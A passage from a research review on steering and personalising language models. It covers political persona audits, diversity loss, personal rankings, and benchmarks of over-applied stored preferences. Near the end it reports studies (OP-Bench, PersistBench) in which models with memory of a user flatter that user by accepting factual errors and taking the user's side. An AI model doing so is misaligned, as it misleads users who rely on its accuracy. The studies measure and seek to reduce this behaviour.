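Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models couldn't follow the other outlook or could but didn't. They showed each model a description of an outlook and asked which answer matched it. Llama's accuracy fell from 76 to 11 per cent, and it couldn't identify the matching answer on most of the questions where steering failed. The researchers then trained the models only to identify matching answers, for both outlooks. Steerability returned to 95 per cent, while the models still gave the favoured answer 90 per cent of the time when nobody specified an outlook.

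This suggests a developer can keep a strong default and still let users override it. The repair might be less general than it looks, because the retraining questions closely resembled those used to test steering. After retraining, free-text answers also followed requests better than they had at the start, though some models produced many malformed answers.

The results also test the earlier calculation that pooled training can turn a modest majority into a near-certain answer. When 75 per cent of simulated raters favoured one outlook, strong reinforcement learning made the model choose it by default 93 per cent of the time, about as often as when all raters agreed. With a 55 per cent majority, the model did so 70 per cent of the time. Steerability also depended on the strength of training. With direct preference optimisation on GPT-4.1 mini, it stayed above 80 per cent when the penalty for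 departing from the original model was strong, but fell below 25 per cent when the penalty was weak.

Dierking and colleagues don't claim that their one-sided training represents what companies do. A commercial assistant also learns from many requests that call for different behaviour, which should help preserve its flexibility. They cite Goyal and colleagues (2025), who showed that during instruction tuning, models at first rely more on context that contradicts memorised facts, and later less. If the same holds for preferences, some post-training makes a model easier to steer, but too much undoes part of the gain.

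### Less varied answers

Post-training also makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked this across the stages of Olmo 3's training by generating 16 answers to each prompt and using sentence embeddings to measure how much their meanings differed. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

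| Version | Example answers | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Since the first two versions went through the same kinds of training in the same order, Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between them to data. The reasoning model was trained on answers written by only two other models, and its answers lost the most diversity on prompts about contested values and on a test of common misconceptions. Turning off its reasoning made it less accurate on many tasks but didn't restore the diversity.

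Some of the loss of variety is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the decline remained on one set of programming problems and 83 per cent on IFEval. The version trained only by reinforcement learning wrote stories as varied as the base model's, but it won only about half of its comparisons with that model, while the other two versions won more than 97 per cent.

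A model with low diversity can still be easy to steer. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much answers vary within one context, but steering depends on how much they change between contexts. For example, a model that always gave one user terse replies and another user long ones would score low on diversity and still be steerable.

Variety matters more when a system personalises by choosing among several drafts, as in best-of-n with a personal reward model, because even a perfect model of the user's taste makes little difference if the drafts are nearly identical. By one measure, 16 answers from Olmo 3's base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with about 1.8 for 16 answers from its post-trained versions.

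### The missing base models

The models in Sorensen and colleagues' comparison had at most 14 billion parameters, and the Olmo 3 models had 7 billion. Larger models might have weaker or more flexible defaults, and Sorensen and colleagues say that nobody has yet confirmed their findings at larger sizes. Outsiders can't make the comparison for many commercial models because the companies restrict access to the base versions. One reason to restrict access is safety, since a base model will continue almost any text, including dangerous text.

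Dierking and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.1 mini only partly get around this problem. They show that further one-sided training can make a closed model harder to steer, but OpenAI had post-trained the model before the experiments began. Only OpenAI could measure whether that earlier training had made it easier or harder to steer.

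## Whether steering works equally well for different users and values

Suppose that 60 of 100 users want a model's default behaviour and the other 40 want something else. If the model always satisfies the 60 and follows the others' requests half the time, 80 per cent of users are satisfied overall, but only 50 per cent of the minority. In general, if a share m of users want the default and the model succeeds with the rest at a rate s, the average is

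m + (1 − m)s

The fewer people who want something other than the model's default, the less failed steering lowers the average success rate. If 10 people in 100 want something else and steering works for half of them, the average is 95 per cent, because the other 90 are satisfied without steering. A high average is therefore weak evidence that steering works for the people who need it.

### How differently users rank models

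How much this matters depends on how far people's preferences differ. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. It ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 users who had made at least 25 comparisons, then measured how closely each personal ranking correlated with the overall one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

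The researchers ranked the models in two ways. Elo, a rating system from chess, processes the votes one at a time. If models a and b have ratings R_a and R_b, the expected score of a is

E_a = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

and a win raises R_a by 32 × (1 − E_a). Every model starts at 1,000, so the winner of a first comparison gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The Bradley–Terry method, the same one that most reward models use, instead considers all of a user's votes together and finds the strength for each model that makes those votes most likely.

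| Personal ranking compared with the overall ranking | Elo | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 43% | 10% |

Gârbacea and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, while Elo smooths it out. But both methods used the same votes, and the gap may come more from how they handle scarce data. The average user asked 59 questions, so each of the 20 models appeared about six times. If a model wins its only two comparisons, Bradley–Terry can give it almost unlimited strength and rank it above a model that won nine out of ten. Elo would raise the first model by about 30 points and the second by about 100. The Bradley–Terry rankings are therefore probably noisier, which would pull their correlation towards zero even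 if everyone had the same taste.

Simulating users who have identical tastes and cast as few votes as the real users did would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Some of the rest may come from what people ask. One user asked mostly about history and government, and might have preferred the models that knew most about them. The votes also date from 2023, when models differed greatly in quality. The Elo result is still reasonable evidence that the overall ranking is a poor guide to what many individuals prefer, but the figure of 0.04 isn't a good measure of how much tastes differ.

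The researchers also tried to predict each user's ratings from the topics and writing style of that user's questions. Their predictions had 35 per cent less error for Elo and 12 per cent less for Bradley–Terry than predicting the average for everyone. However, they tested the method on only 18 users, and they chose the design of their networks by how well it worked on those same 18.

### Why some directions look easier

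If people want different things, a model has to be able to move in different directions from its default. Miehling and colleagues measured this with a steerability index for each direction of a trait. Let p be the model's profile before steering, which describes how often its yes-or-no answers express the trait, and let p_k be its profile after k statements in the prompt. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the profiles it would have if every answer went one way or the other. The index for the positive direction is

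γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(p_k, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability, multiplied by the distance it has to travel, that turns one profile into the other. The index for the negative direction swaps p⁺ and p⁻ in the numerator.

The six models, all small and from 2024 or earlier, generally moved further in the negative direction, for instance towards being less agreeable. Given one statement about a personality trait, Llama 3 8B moved an average of 0.66 in the negative direction and 0.20 in the positive one. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models are harder to steer in some directions than in others.

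Part of this asymmetry comes from the formula, which divides by the whole scale instead of the room a model has left to move. Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80 per cent of the time. Steering it up to 90 per cent gives a positive index of about 0.1, and steering it down to 30 per cent gives a negative index of about 0.5. Yet the model has covered half of the available room upward and five-eighths of it downward. Llama moved down by 0.66, so it must have started at least about two-thirds of the way up the scale, with at most 0.34 above it. Its positive index of 0.20 is therefore more than half of the room it had.

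*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gives a clear example of the same effect. On a left–right economic scale, Google's Gemma 3 12B started at −2.73. A laissez-faire persona moved it to +6.94 and a Marxist one to −7.42. The model moved about twice as far to the right as to the left but finished at a similar distance from the centre either way, and only the final position matters to a right-wing user.

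### An audit of seven models' political range

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. In May 2026, each model answered 70 questions ten times without a persona and ten times with each of 12 political personas, described in 70 to 250 words in the system message. The models answered on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, giving 63,700 answers in total.

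The persona accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in economic scores and 93 per cent in scores for progressive or traditional social views. The choice of model accounted for less than 3 per cent on either scale. The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas from opposite ends of the spectrum. But they would have been lower if any model had kept its default views regardless of persona, and none did. This is good evidence that prompts are enough, at least for getting a current model to express a persona's opinions in a questionnaire.

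Differences in how models responded to particular personas explained a further 8 per cent of the economic variation and 5 per cent of the social variation. On a scale of 0 to 100, the hardline right-wing persona moved the models by 52 points on average and the radical left-wing one by 38. But most models started on the left, and the models finished 11 points from the right-wing end with the first persona and 8 points from the left-wing end with the second. Bućan and colleagues therefore argue that earlier reports that models are easier to steer rightwards may reflect where the models started.

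That explanation works less well for personas about state authority and personal liberty. On this scale, where 100 is full liberty, the models started near the middle, at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them to about 6, 89 per cent of the way to the end. The libertarian persona moved them up by 29 points, only about two-thirds of the way to the other end. Perhaps the authoritarian description was more extreme, or the questions gave a libertarian fewer chances to score highly. If neither is true, a libertarian user would get a weaker version of her views than an authoritarian user would.

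Stronger wording did not always help. Under the most radical left-wing persona, five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers than they had under the middle version. A shift to neutral answers doesn't explain this, since their share fell from 38 per cent of responses without a persona to 2 per cent with this one. Bućan and colleagues can't tell whether safety training, the limits of the questionnaire or something else caused the reversal.

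### People whose views don't fit a familiar package

A user may be left-wing on economics and traditional about family life. Liu, Diab and Fried studied such combinations in 2024, using personas with traits that seldom occur together in survey data. Miehling and colleagues report that models were harder to steer towards these personas than towards more typical ones. Models have similar difficulty with requests for formal but easy prose, which also combine traits that don't usually occur together.

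Bućan and colleagues found that the problem persists in newer models. They wrote four more personas, each specifying a view on economics and a view on state authority, and ran each five times per model. The table shows how far the models finished from the requested corner of a 100-by-100 square. The centre of the square is 71 points from every corner.

| Model | Left and libertarian, or right and authoritarian | Left and authoritarian, or right and libertarian |
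|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 27.7 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 28.1 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5 | 31.1 | 33.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 43.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 44.5 | 48.8 |

Six of the seven models finished closer to the combinations in the first column, but the gap ranged from under 3 points for GPT-5 to over 11 for Kimi. Kimi moved furthest on average in the main study, so a model can be very responsive in general and still serve some users noticeably worse. When the researchers combined economic views with progressive or traditional social ones, all seven models did 6 to 13 points better with left-wing progressives and right-wing traditionalists than with the other two combinations.

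The personas in the table didn't mention tradition or progress, but the models changed their answers on those subjects too. The right-wing authoritarian persona moved every model's answers past the midpoint to the traditional side. People with those politics may often hold traditional views, so this could be a sensible guess about a typical person, but it would be a mistake for anyone who had described her politics because they were unusual.

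The questionnaire may exaggerate the difficulty. One question can count towards several scales, so some extreme combinations of scores may be hard to reach whatever a model answers. The researchers say that only another questionnaire could settle this. Forced choices also hide ambivalence. A model might still combine right-wing and libertarian views well in an essay for someone who holds both.

Bućan and colleagues write that prompts can move a model's starting point, but that closing gaps in the positions it can reach requires changing its activations or weights. Their experiments included no training, so this is a prediction. Singh and colleagues' study gives it some support, since training helped even simulated film-review readers whose combination of tastes was missing from the training data.

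### The norms of online communities

Political questionnaires cover a small part of what divides people. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as parents and people who have chosen not to have children, or fans of Apple and fans of Android. For each subject that both communities discussed, GPT-4o read a sample of their comments and wrote questions with answers typical of each community. The researchers then gave the tested models 12 such questions and answers as examples and asked them multiple-choice questions about the same subject.

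The best of the 13 models chose the community's answer about 65 per cent of the time, and the paper compares this with 81 per cent for people. That comparison is shaky because the human figure seems to be Cohen's kappa (0.815), which measures agreement beyond chance. With two equally common options, it corresponds to about 91 per cent raw agreement. The people also chose between only two answers, while the sample question for models has at least three. People probably do better than these models, but the size of the gap is unclear and depends on GPT-4o's estimate of what each community thinks.

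The differences between subjects are more informative, because every model faced the same questions. Most models did well on diet, religion and self-improvement, where the best scored over 70 per cent, and all did worse on music and technology. Chen and colleagues suggest that communities with an ideology have clearer norms than communities with a shared taste. If so, a model can more easily choose the right answer for a strict vegan than for someone who prefers one kind of music to another, even if both describe their preferences equally clearly. On abortion, Qwen2.5 32B chose the right answer 81 per cent of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 28 per cent, so the choice of model can matter a lot to some users.

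Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned separate copies of five open models for each community, and in most cases this worked less well than putting examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5 14B scored 61 per cent with examples and 57 per cent after fine-tuning. The smallest models gained more from fine-tuning than the larger ones did. The researchers had limited data for each community and suggest that prompting works better in that situation. Most individual users also have limited data.

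The best way to describe a group in the prompt also varied by model. Two Claude models did best when the prompt contained only the community's name, whereas most other models needed examples of what its members say. A name is enough only if the model already knows the group well, so people in small or new communities would have to supply examples.

### Values and surface style

Examples carry their own risk because a user's choices can have several explanations. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) describes a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment options. By coincidence, they all work in family medicine. An assistant that mistook this coincidence for her reason would recommend only family doctors, instead of any doctor who explains things well.

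Their experiment deliberately creates such coincidences. A model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers, say, an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that acts justly and writes informally. It then predicts whether she would choose a harm-avoiding agent that writes informally or a just one that writes formally. Predicting the first means the model has followed the value rather than the style. The researchers used 11 values, including fidelity, tradition and benevolence, and checked with crowdworkers that people regarded them as deeper than the 20 surface features.

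Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the underlying value 30 per cent of the time on average, and every one was below 50 per cent. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse on average. When the prompt explicitly told the models to follow the underlying value, the rate rose to 33 per cent. When they reasoned step by step without that instruction, it fell to 25 per cent, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features.

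Following the value isn't obviously the right answer, because the examples fit both explanations equally. A model with no other information should split its predictions evenly. People never took the same test. Participants in the human checks were right 91 per cent of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, and the models also did well when they had that information. The 30 per cent figure shows a strong bias towards one explanation, which helps users who care about formality but fails those who chose for a deeper reason.

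The bias also differed between values. Models followed tradition 51 per cent of the time and universalism (concern for all people) 42 per cent, while fidelity and self-improvement came last. Someone who chooses based on fidelity is therefore more likely to be misread than someone who chooses based on tradition, even when their choices are equally consistent.

Personal reward weights would not solve this by themselves. Suppose a user's weights for a value and a style are w_v and w_s, and the option she prefers always scores one point higher on both. Her comparisons then depend only on the sum w_v + w_s, so weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit them equally well. The new choice depends on w_v − w_s, which her earlier comparisons don't determine. A system would have to ask her or show her a pair that separates the two features, as PReF might when it picks the most uncertain comparison.

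Values may also have little to do with most everyday choices. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined people's written reasons for preferring one answer to another. Only 11.4 per cent of the comments mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 per cent factual accuracy. Comments about values did not become steadily more common as the values expressed in the two answers diverged. A system that treats each preferred answer as evidence of the user's values will often be wrong, because a user may choose an answer for its accuracy despite disliking its values.

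### Imitating a group and serving its members

Much of the research on steering towards groups tests whether a model can reproduce their survey answers. Doing this well shows that the model has some knowledge of the group, but serving one of its members is a different task. If 70 per cent of a group agrees with a statement, a model that always agrees on the group's behalf misrepresents the other 30 per cent. Even a member of the majority may not want her opinions repeated to her. She may want a fair account of a tax proposal she dislikes, or help with a letter unrelated to her politics.

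*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three ways of mentioning a country in a prompt are interchangeable. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models answered 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of language and country. The prompt said that the user came from the country, told the model to play someone from there, or asked it to predict how people there would answer. For three of the four models, prediction brought the answers closest to those of real respondents. Adapting to a user and playing a role worked less well or less consistently.

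The models evidently had more information about these populations than they used when adapting to a user. This could be a failure of steering, or it could be appropriate, because a person's country is weak evidence about her views. The survey can't distinguish between the two. Mentioning a country helped most on prominent subjects such as religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

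A model that matches a group's answers on each question may still miss which opinions people hold together. Suppose half of a population supports one policy and the other half supports a rival one. A model that gets both percentages right but treats the questions as unrelated will show a quarter of people supporting both policies, when no one does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey. It compared prompting the model to speak as a member of a group with using adapters trained on Reddit posts from that group.

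The adapters came closer than prompting to the real answers on individual questions, while prompting was marginally better at reproducing the correlations between answers, though neither came close to the human correlations. Williams and colleagues calculated these correlations from the average answers of only ten groups, such as women, Germans and conservatives, so each one rests on ten points. They describe differences between groups and can't show whether a model captures how one person's opinions fit together.

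Telling a reward model which group a user belongs to doesn't appear to help either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) added descriptions of 180 demographic groups to reward models' prompts and found almost no statistically significant effects. Most models matched people's opinions better without the description. A developer who wants rewards to depend on the user would therefore have to train the reward model on who made each judgement, as the personalised methods do.

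### Language, dialect and culture

A prompt may also work differently in different languages. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) gave models prompts that favoured either government power or individual rights, then measured how much their support for restricting rights changed. Gemma 3 27B responded strongly in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more in some languages than in others. Resistance may be desirable here, since a model that readily endorses restrictions is easy to misuse, but a developer would presumably want it to be the same in every language.

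Results also vary with the culture that a model is asked to reflect. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) used activation steering to make Gemma 2 9B's writing reflect a particular country's culture. Steering produced output more faithful to the culture than a written request did in 48 per cent of comparisons, and less faithful output in 24 per cent. Combining the two methods beat the written request alone in 55 per cent. But the effect differed substantially between countries, and for some cultures the steering vector worked only if the prompt also named the country. Steering towards Japan also made answers more similar to those for South Korea and China, so the method partly captured the culture of the region rather than that of Japan alone.

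Steering also works unevenly in models that judge images. In *Jury Duty* (2026), asking a model to rate pictures as someone from the culture depicted reduced its average error from 1.09 to 0.81 points. Ratings from five of the six models moved further towards those of Chinese raters than towards those of American raters. For some pictures of Chinese food and drink, even the strongest American persona left ratings more than a point above those of the Americans who liked the pictures least. Lengthening the persona description or changing the prompt's language had very little effect, so better wording seems unlikely to close that gap.

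Ziems and colleagues note that models trained mostly on standard language often perform worse for marginalised linguistic communities. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines how models continue posts that contain features such as the habitual "be" or "finna". A user who writes this way and gets standard English back has to notice the change and ask for her own dialect, whereas a speaker of standard English gets it by default. The researchers used activation steering to counter this bias. Steering changed scores on general knowledge and arithmetic by between −1.5 and +2.5 points, which is within the margin of error, so it doesn't seem to make the models less capable.

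## Whether models know when a preference should not apply

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the case of a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee but whose payment wristband has just enough credit for the self-serve coffee urn. When he asked what to order at a market hall counter, the model told him to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to another shop for coffee. The answer respected his preference but was little use to him, because he could afford only the urn.

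A model over-applies a remembered preference when it uses it in a situation that calls for setting it aside. The assistants in MemPABench made a similar mistake when they applied a rule from private life to work. PrefEval can't detect over-application because every preference in it applies.

### The same request in two situations

PairPref contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The two situations in each pair share a preference and a request and differ only in their circumstances. In the other half of the coffee pair, the wristband has plenty of credit, so the assistant should recommend the pour-over. Other pairs change who will share a meal, how much time the user has or how he feels. The situations never tell the model outright to follow or ignore the preference. GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, which cover 45 preferences about subjects such as food, films and daily routines.

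The model receives the preference in a list with 15 other memories, along with an instruction to use memories when relevant without forcing them into the answer. In the selection track, it chooses from the same four replies in both situations. One reply follows the preference, two set it aside (one of them openly), and the last answers a different question. In the free-generation track, the model writes its own answer, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judges whether the answer relies on the preference and whether it suits the situation. The model succeeds on a pair only if it gets both situations right, so a model that always follows the preference fails every pair.

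| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
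| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Every model did better than random choice, which would succeed on 12.5 per cent of pairs. Random choice has a one-in-four chance of picking the reply that follows the preference in one situation and a one-in-two chance of picking a reply that sets it aside in the other. Lu and colleagues warn that success rates in the two tracks aren't directly comparable, because the tracks have different rules for scoring and excluding answers.

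A better comparison uses only the pairs for which a model had already chosen suitable replies in both situations. Claude Opus 5 had done so for 719 of the 1,067 pairs with usable written answers, but in 641 of those (89 per cent) its own answers still used the preference both times. The figure for the other models ranged from 72 to 92 per cent. The models could often distinguish the two situations when choosing between replies, but they seldom acted on the difference when writing their own.

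The stored preference caused most of this behaviour. With the memories, GPT-6 Astra's written answers scored 78 out of 100 for reliance on the preference where it applied and 67 where it didn't. When the researchers removed the memories, both scores fell to about 11. The length of the memory list doesn't seem to be the reason, because cutting it from 16 memories to five did not consistently improve results in the selection track.

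### What a stricter prompt changed

Lu and colleagues also tried a prompt explaining that a preference can be true of the user without applying to the task. In the selection track, all eight models then wrongly followed the preference less often. For Claude Opus 5, the rate fell from 11.5 to 3.6 per cent. But seven of the eight also followed the preference less often where it did apply, and for Opus that rate fell from 76.4 to 67.6 per cent. Part of the improvement therefore came from the models using memories less in general.

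The researchers report results for written answers from five models.

| Model | Used the preference in both, ordinary prompt | Stricter prompt | Suitable answers in both, ordinary prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 54.0% | 17.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.1% | 72.5% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.8% | 85.2% | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3% | 84.6% | 13.5% | 11.9% |
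| Kimi K3 | 83.6% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 9.5% |

Only Astra improved substantially, and it still used the preference in both situations more than half the time. This is evidence against the view that prompts are enough, because the models had the preference, the situation and an explicit warning in their context. Another wording might work better, though, since the researchers tried only one stricter version.

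The benchmark has several weaknesses. One model judged all the written answers, including those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model from the same family, and no person checked its judgements. The researchers also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as recommending one drink if the user has the credit and another if he doesn't. Some users would be quite happy with such an answer. These exclusions, together with invalid answers, removed between 6 and 18 per cent of each model's pairs.

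People can also disagree about when a preference applies. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer no coffee to another kind. Two annotators reviewed 200 pairs of situations and agreed for 98 per cent of them that the preference applied in only one of the two. But the researchers had revised 107 of those pairs beforehand, while the models were tested on the original versions. Unclear cases probably explain some of the models' failures, but probably not most.

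### Jokes and emojis in formal letters

People are less likely to disagree about whether a preference should apply in formal writing. A user may like emojis in everyday chat but not want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models the stored memories of 10 invented users and asked the models to write to 39 recipients, such as a tax agent or a loan officer. Each user had five preferences, covering role, style, tone, markers such as emojis, and a nickname. The researchers based these categories on ChatGPT's personality settings.

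Three of the researchers independently decided which preferences suited each letter, and the benchmark includes only the preferences on which they all agreed. For example, a message to the tax agent can use bold type but not a humorous tone. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that a model applied, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable ones that it applied. The table shows both rates for four of the ten models, with the ordinary prompt and with one that included an instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences.

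| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied, ordinary prompt | Selective prompt | Suitable preferences applied, ordinary prompt | Selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, one model sent a tenant-screening company a rental history written in the style of a comedian, and another signed a message to an insurance agent "Rambo". All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting did not cause these mistakes. Emojis and nicknames were especially hard to suppress.

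Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that follow preferences more strongly also over-apply them more. Their weakest model, Mistral 7B, fits this pattern. It applied only 38 per cent of unsuitable preferences, but also only 50 per cent of suitable ones. The four models in the table fit less well, because they applied suitable preferences about equally often while their misapplication rates differed by up to 45 points. A model can evidently apply fewer unsuitable preferences without also applying fewer suitable ones.

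The selective prompt is good evidence for the prompting view. It cut Gemini's misapplication rate by 74 points and its appropriate application rate by only 4. Prompting probably worked better here than in PairPref because the recipient's name makes the formal setting obvious, whereas in PairPref the model has to work out what a nearly empty wristband means for a coffee drinker. Even with this prompt, GPT-5.2 applied about one in five unsuitable preferences.

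### Why writing an answer changes the decision

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) investigates why models can recognise an unsuitable preference and still use it. When Gemma 4 31B was asked only to label the preferences in BenchPreS, it correctly marked 99 per cent of the unsuitable ones for suppression. But when it wrote the letters, the same preferences scored 9.44 for leakage on a scale from 1 to 10.

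Using linear probes, the researchers could still recover the correct label from the models' internal states while the models were preparing to write. They then asked models to label each preference before writing the answer. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, models more often chose a wrong label and followed it than chose the right label and ignored it. Having to write an answer could also change the labels. Ministral 3 8B suppressed 84 per cent of the unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when it only had to label them, but 19 per cent when it also had to write the letter.

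For each preference, Jang and colleagues calculated a score from the probabilities the model gave to the two labels:

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

The researchers found that models made more mistakes mainly because all their scores had moved towards "apply", and less because their scores for suitable and unsuitable preferences had become harder to tell apart. The shift appeared even when the prompt only mentioned that an answer would follow and the model hadn't yet written anything.

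A general shift is fairly easy to correct. Jang and colleagues estimated the shift on separate examples and subtracted it from every score. If an unsuitable preference has a score of 1, for instance, the model has a 73 per cent chance of applying it. Subtracting 2 reduces this to 27 per cent. The correction reduced leakage and mostly preserved the use of suitable preferences. It requires no training, but it does require access to the model's probabilities at run time, so it is a tool for developers rather than users.

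A developer could also choose the size of the correction according to how bad each mistake is. If applying an unsuitable preference is C times as bad as leaving out a suitable one, and p is the probability that the preference is suitable, the model should apply it only when p > C(1 − p). For a well-calibrated log-odds score s, this is the same as s > ln C. For example, if a joke in a letter to a court is nine times as bad as a letter without the user's favourite formatting, the threshold is about 2.2, so the model should apply a preference only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that the preference is suitable.

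Labelling the preferences before writing also reduced leakage for every model on every dataset, although sometimes only slightly. On BenchPreS, Qwen3.5 27B's leakage fell from 9.51 to 3.12, while its score for following suitable preferences rose from 7.85 to 8.01. Gemma's leakage fell further, to 1.83, but it followed fewer suitable preferences. An assistant could do this labelling in the background, without asking the user for a better prompt. These experiments used open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

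### When memory encourages agreement

Over-application does more harm when the stored information is a belief. An assistant that knows a user's views may agree with them at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions that contain factual errors related to a user's interests, and with moral or social disputes in which the model might simply take the user's side. The table shows scores without memory and with retrieved memories, from 0 (complete sycophancy) to 100 (complete resistance).

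| Model | Factual errors, no memory | With memory | Disputes, no memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 38.6 | 83.4 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 61.6 | 87.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.4 | 59.8 | 94.0 | 60.2 |

The same models accepted far more errors when they had memories of the user. This comparison is more informative than the headline result, a fall of 26.2 to 61.1 per cent in the overall score when models have memory, because that score also penalises repetition and unnecessary personal references, which a model can hardly make if it knows nothing about the user. The models tested are old by current standards.

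Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model answered. Some raised the overall score by up to 20 per cent but reduced performance on an ordinary memory test by up to 8.5 per cent. The methods that kept memory performance stable raised the overall score by at most 6.7 per cent.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including more recent ones. In 200 cases that tested sycophancy, the memory contained a belief or trait of the user, and the question called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was 97.8 per cent. Another 200 cases tested whether memories from one part of life leaked into answers to unrelated questions, and the median failure rate was 53 per cent. GPT-5.2 did best in both sets, failing 59 per cent of the sycophancy cases and 4 per cent of the leakage cases. Gemini 3 Pro used helpful memories correctly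 in 96 per cent of a further set of cases, but failed every sycophancy case.

The researchers used a search procedure to find cases in which models failed, and they counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad, so these figures don't show how often assistants flatter users across all conversations. If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in three is 1 − (1 − p)³. A rate of 97.8 per cent corresponds to a p of about 72 per cent, and a rate of 53 per cent to about 22 per cent. Answers to the same question probably tend to fail together, so the real rates for single answers should lie between these values and the published ones.

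Filtering memories by relevance didn't solve the problem. When another model selected the memories for each question, leakage fell from 50 to 31 per cent, but sycophancy barely changed. A user's opinion about an investment is relevant to a question about that investment, so the filter can keep it, and the mistake is to treat it as evidence. A strict similarity filter reduced sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent, but it removed so many memories that the models failed 97 per cent of the cases in which they needed one.

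An automatically optimised prompt struck a better balance. Its instructions were to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as fact. Pulipaka and colleagues still conclude that prompts alone are insufficient, and suggest that post-training could penalise inappropriate use of memories.

### Limits that developers set

Applying a preference too broadly is different from steering the model in a way its developer forbids. OpenAI's safety rules, for example, stay the same whichever personality a ChatGPT user chooses. The company's 2023 warning about sycophantic systems also implies that a warmth setting should change how a correction sounds but not whether the model makes it.

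Such limits don't cover the coffee or the court letter, since users are free to ask for pour-overs and emojis. The model has to judge whether this user would want his preference followed this time, and no fixed rule can replace that judgement in every case.

### Training for restraint

Training that rewards only preference following could make over-application worse. Suppose a share q of the training examples call for setting the preference aside. If the reward checks only whether an answer reflects the preference, a model that always applies it gets a perfect score, whatever q is. If the reward also requires the model to set the preference aside in those examples, the same model scores 1 − q. If q is 5 per cent, it still scores 0.95 and has little to gain from learning to tell the situations apart. If the two situations are equally common, as in PairPref, it scores only 0.5.

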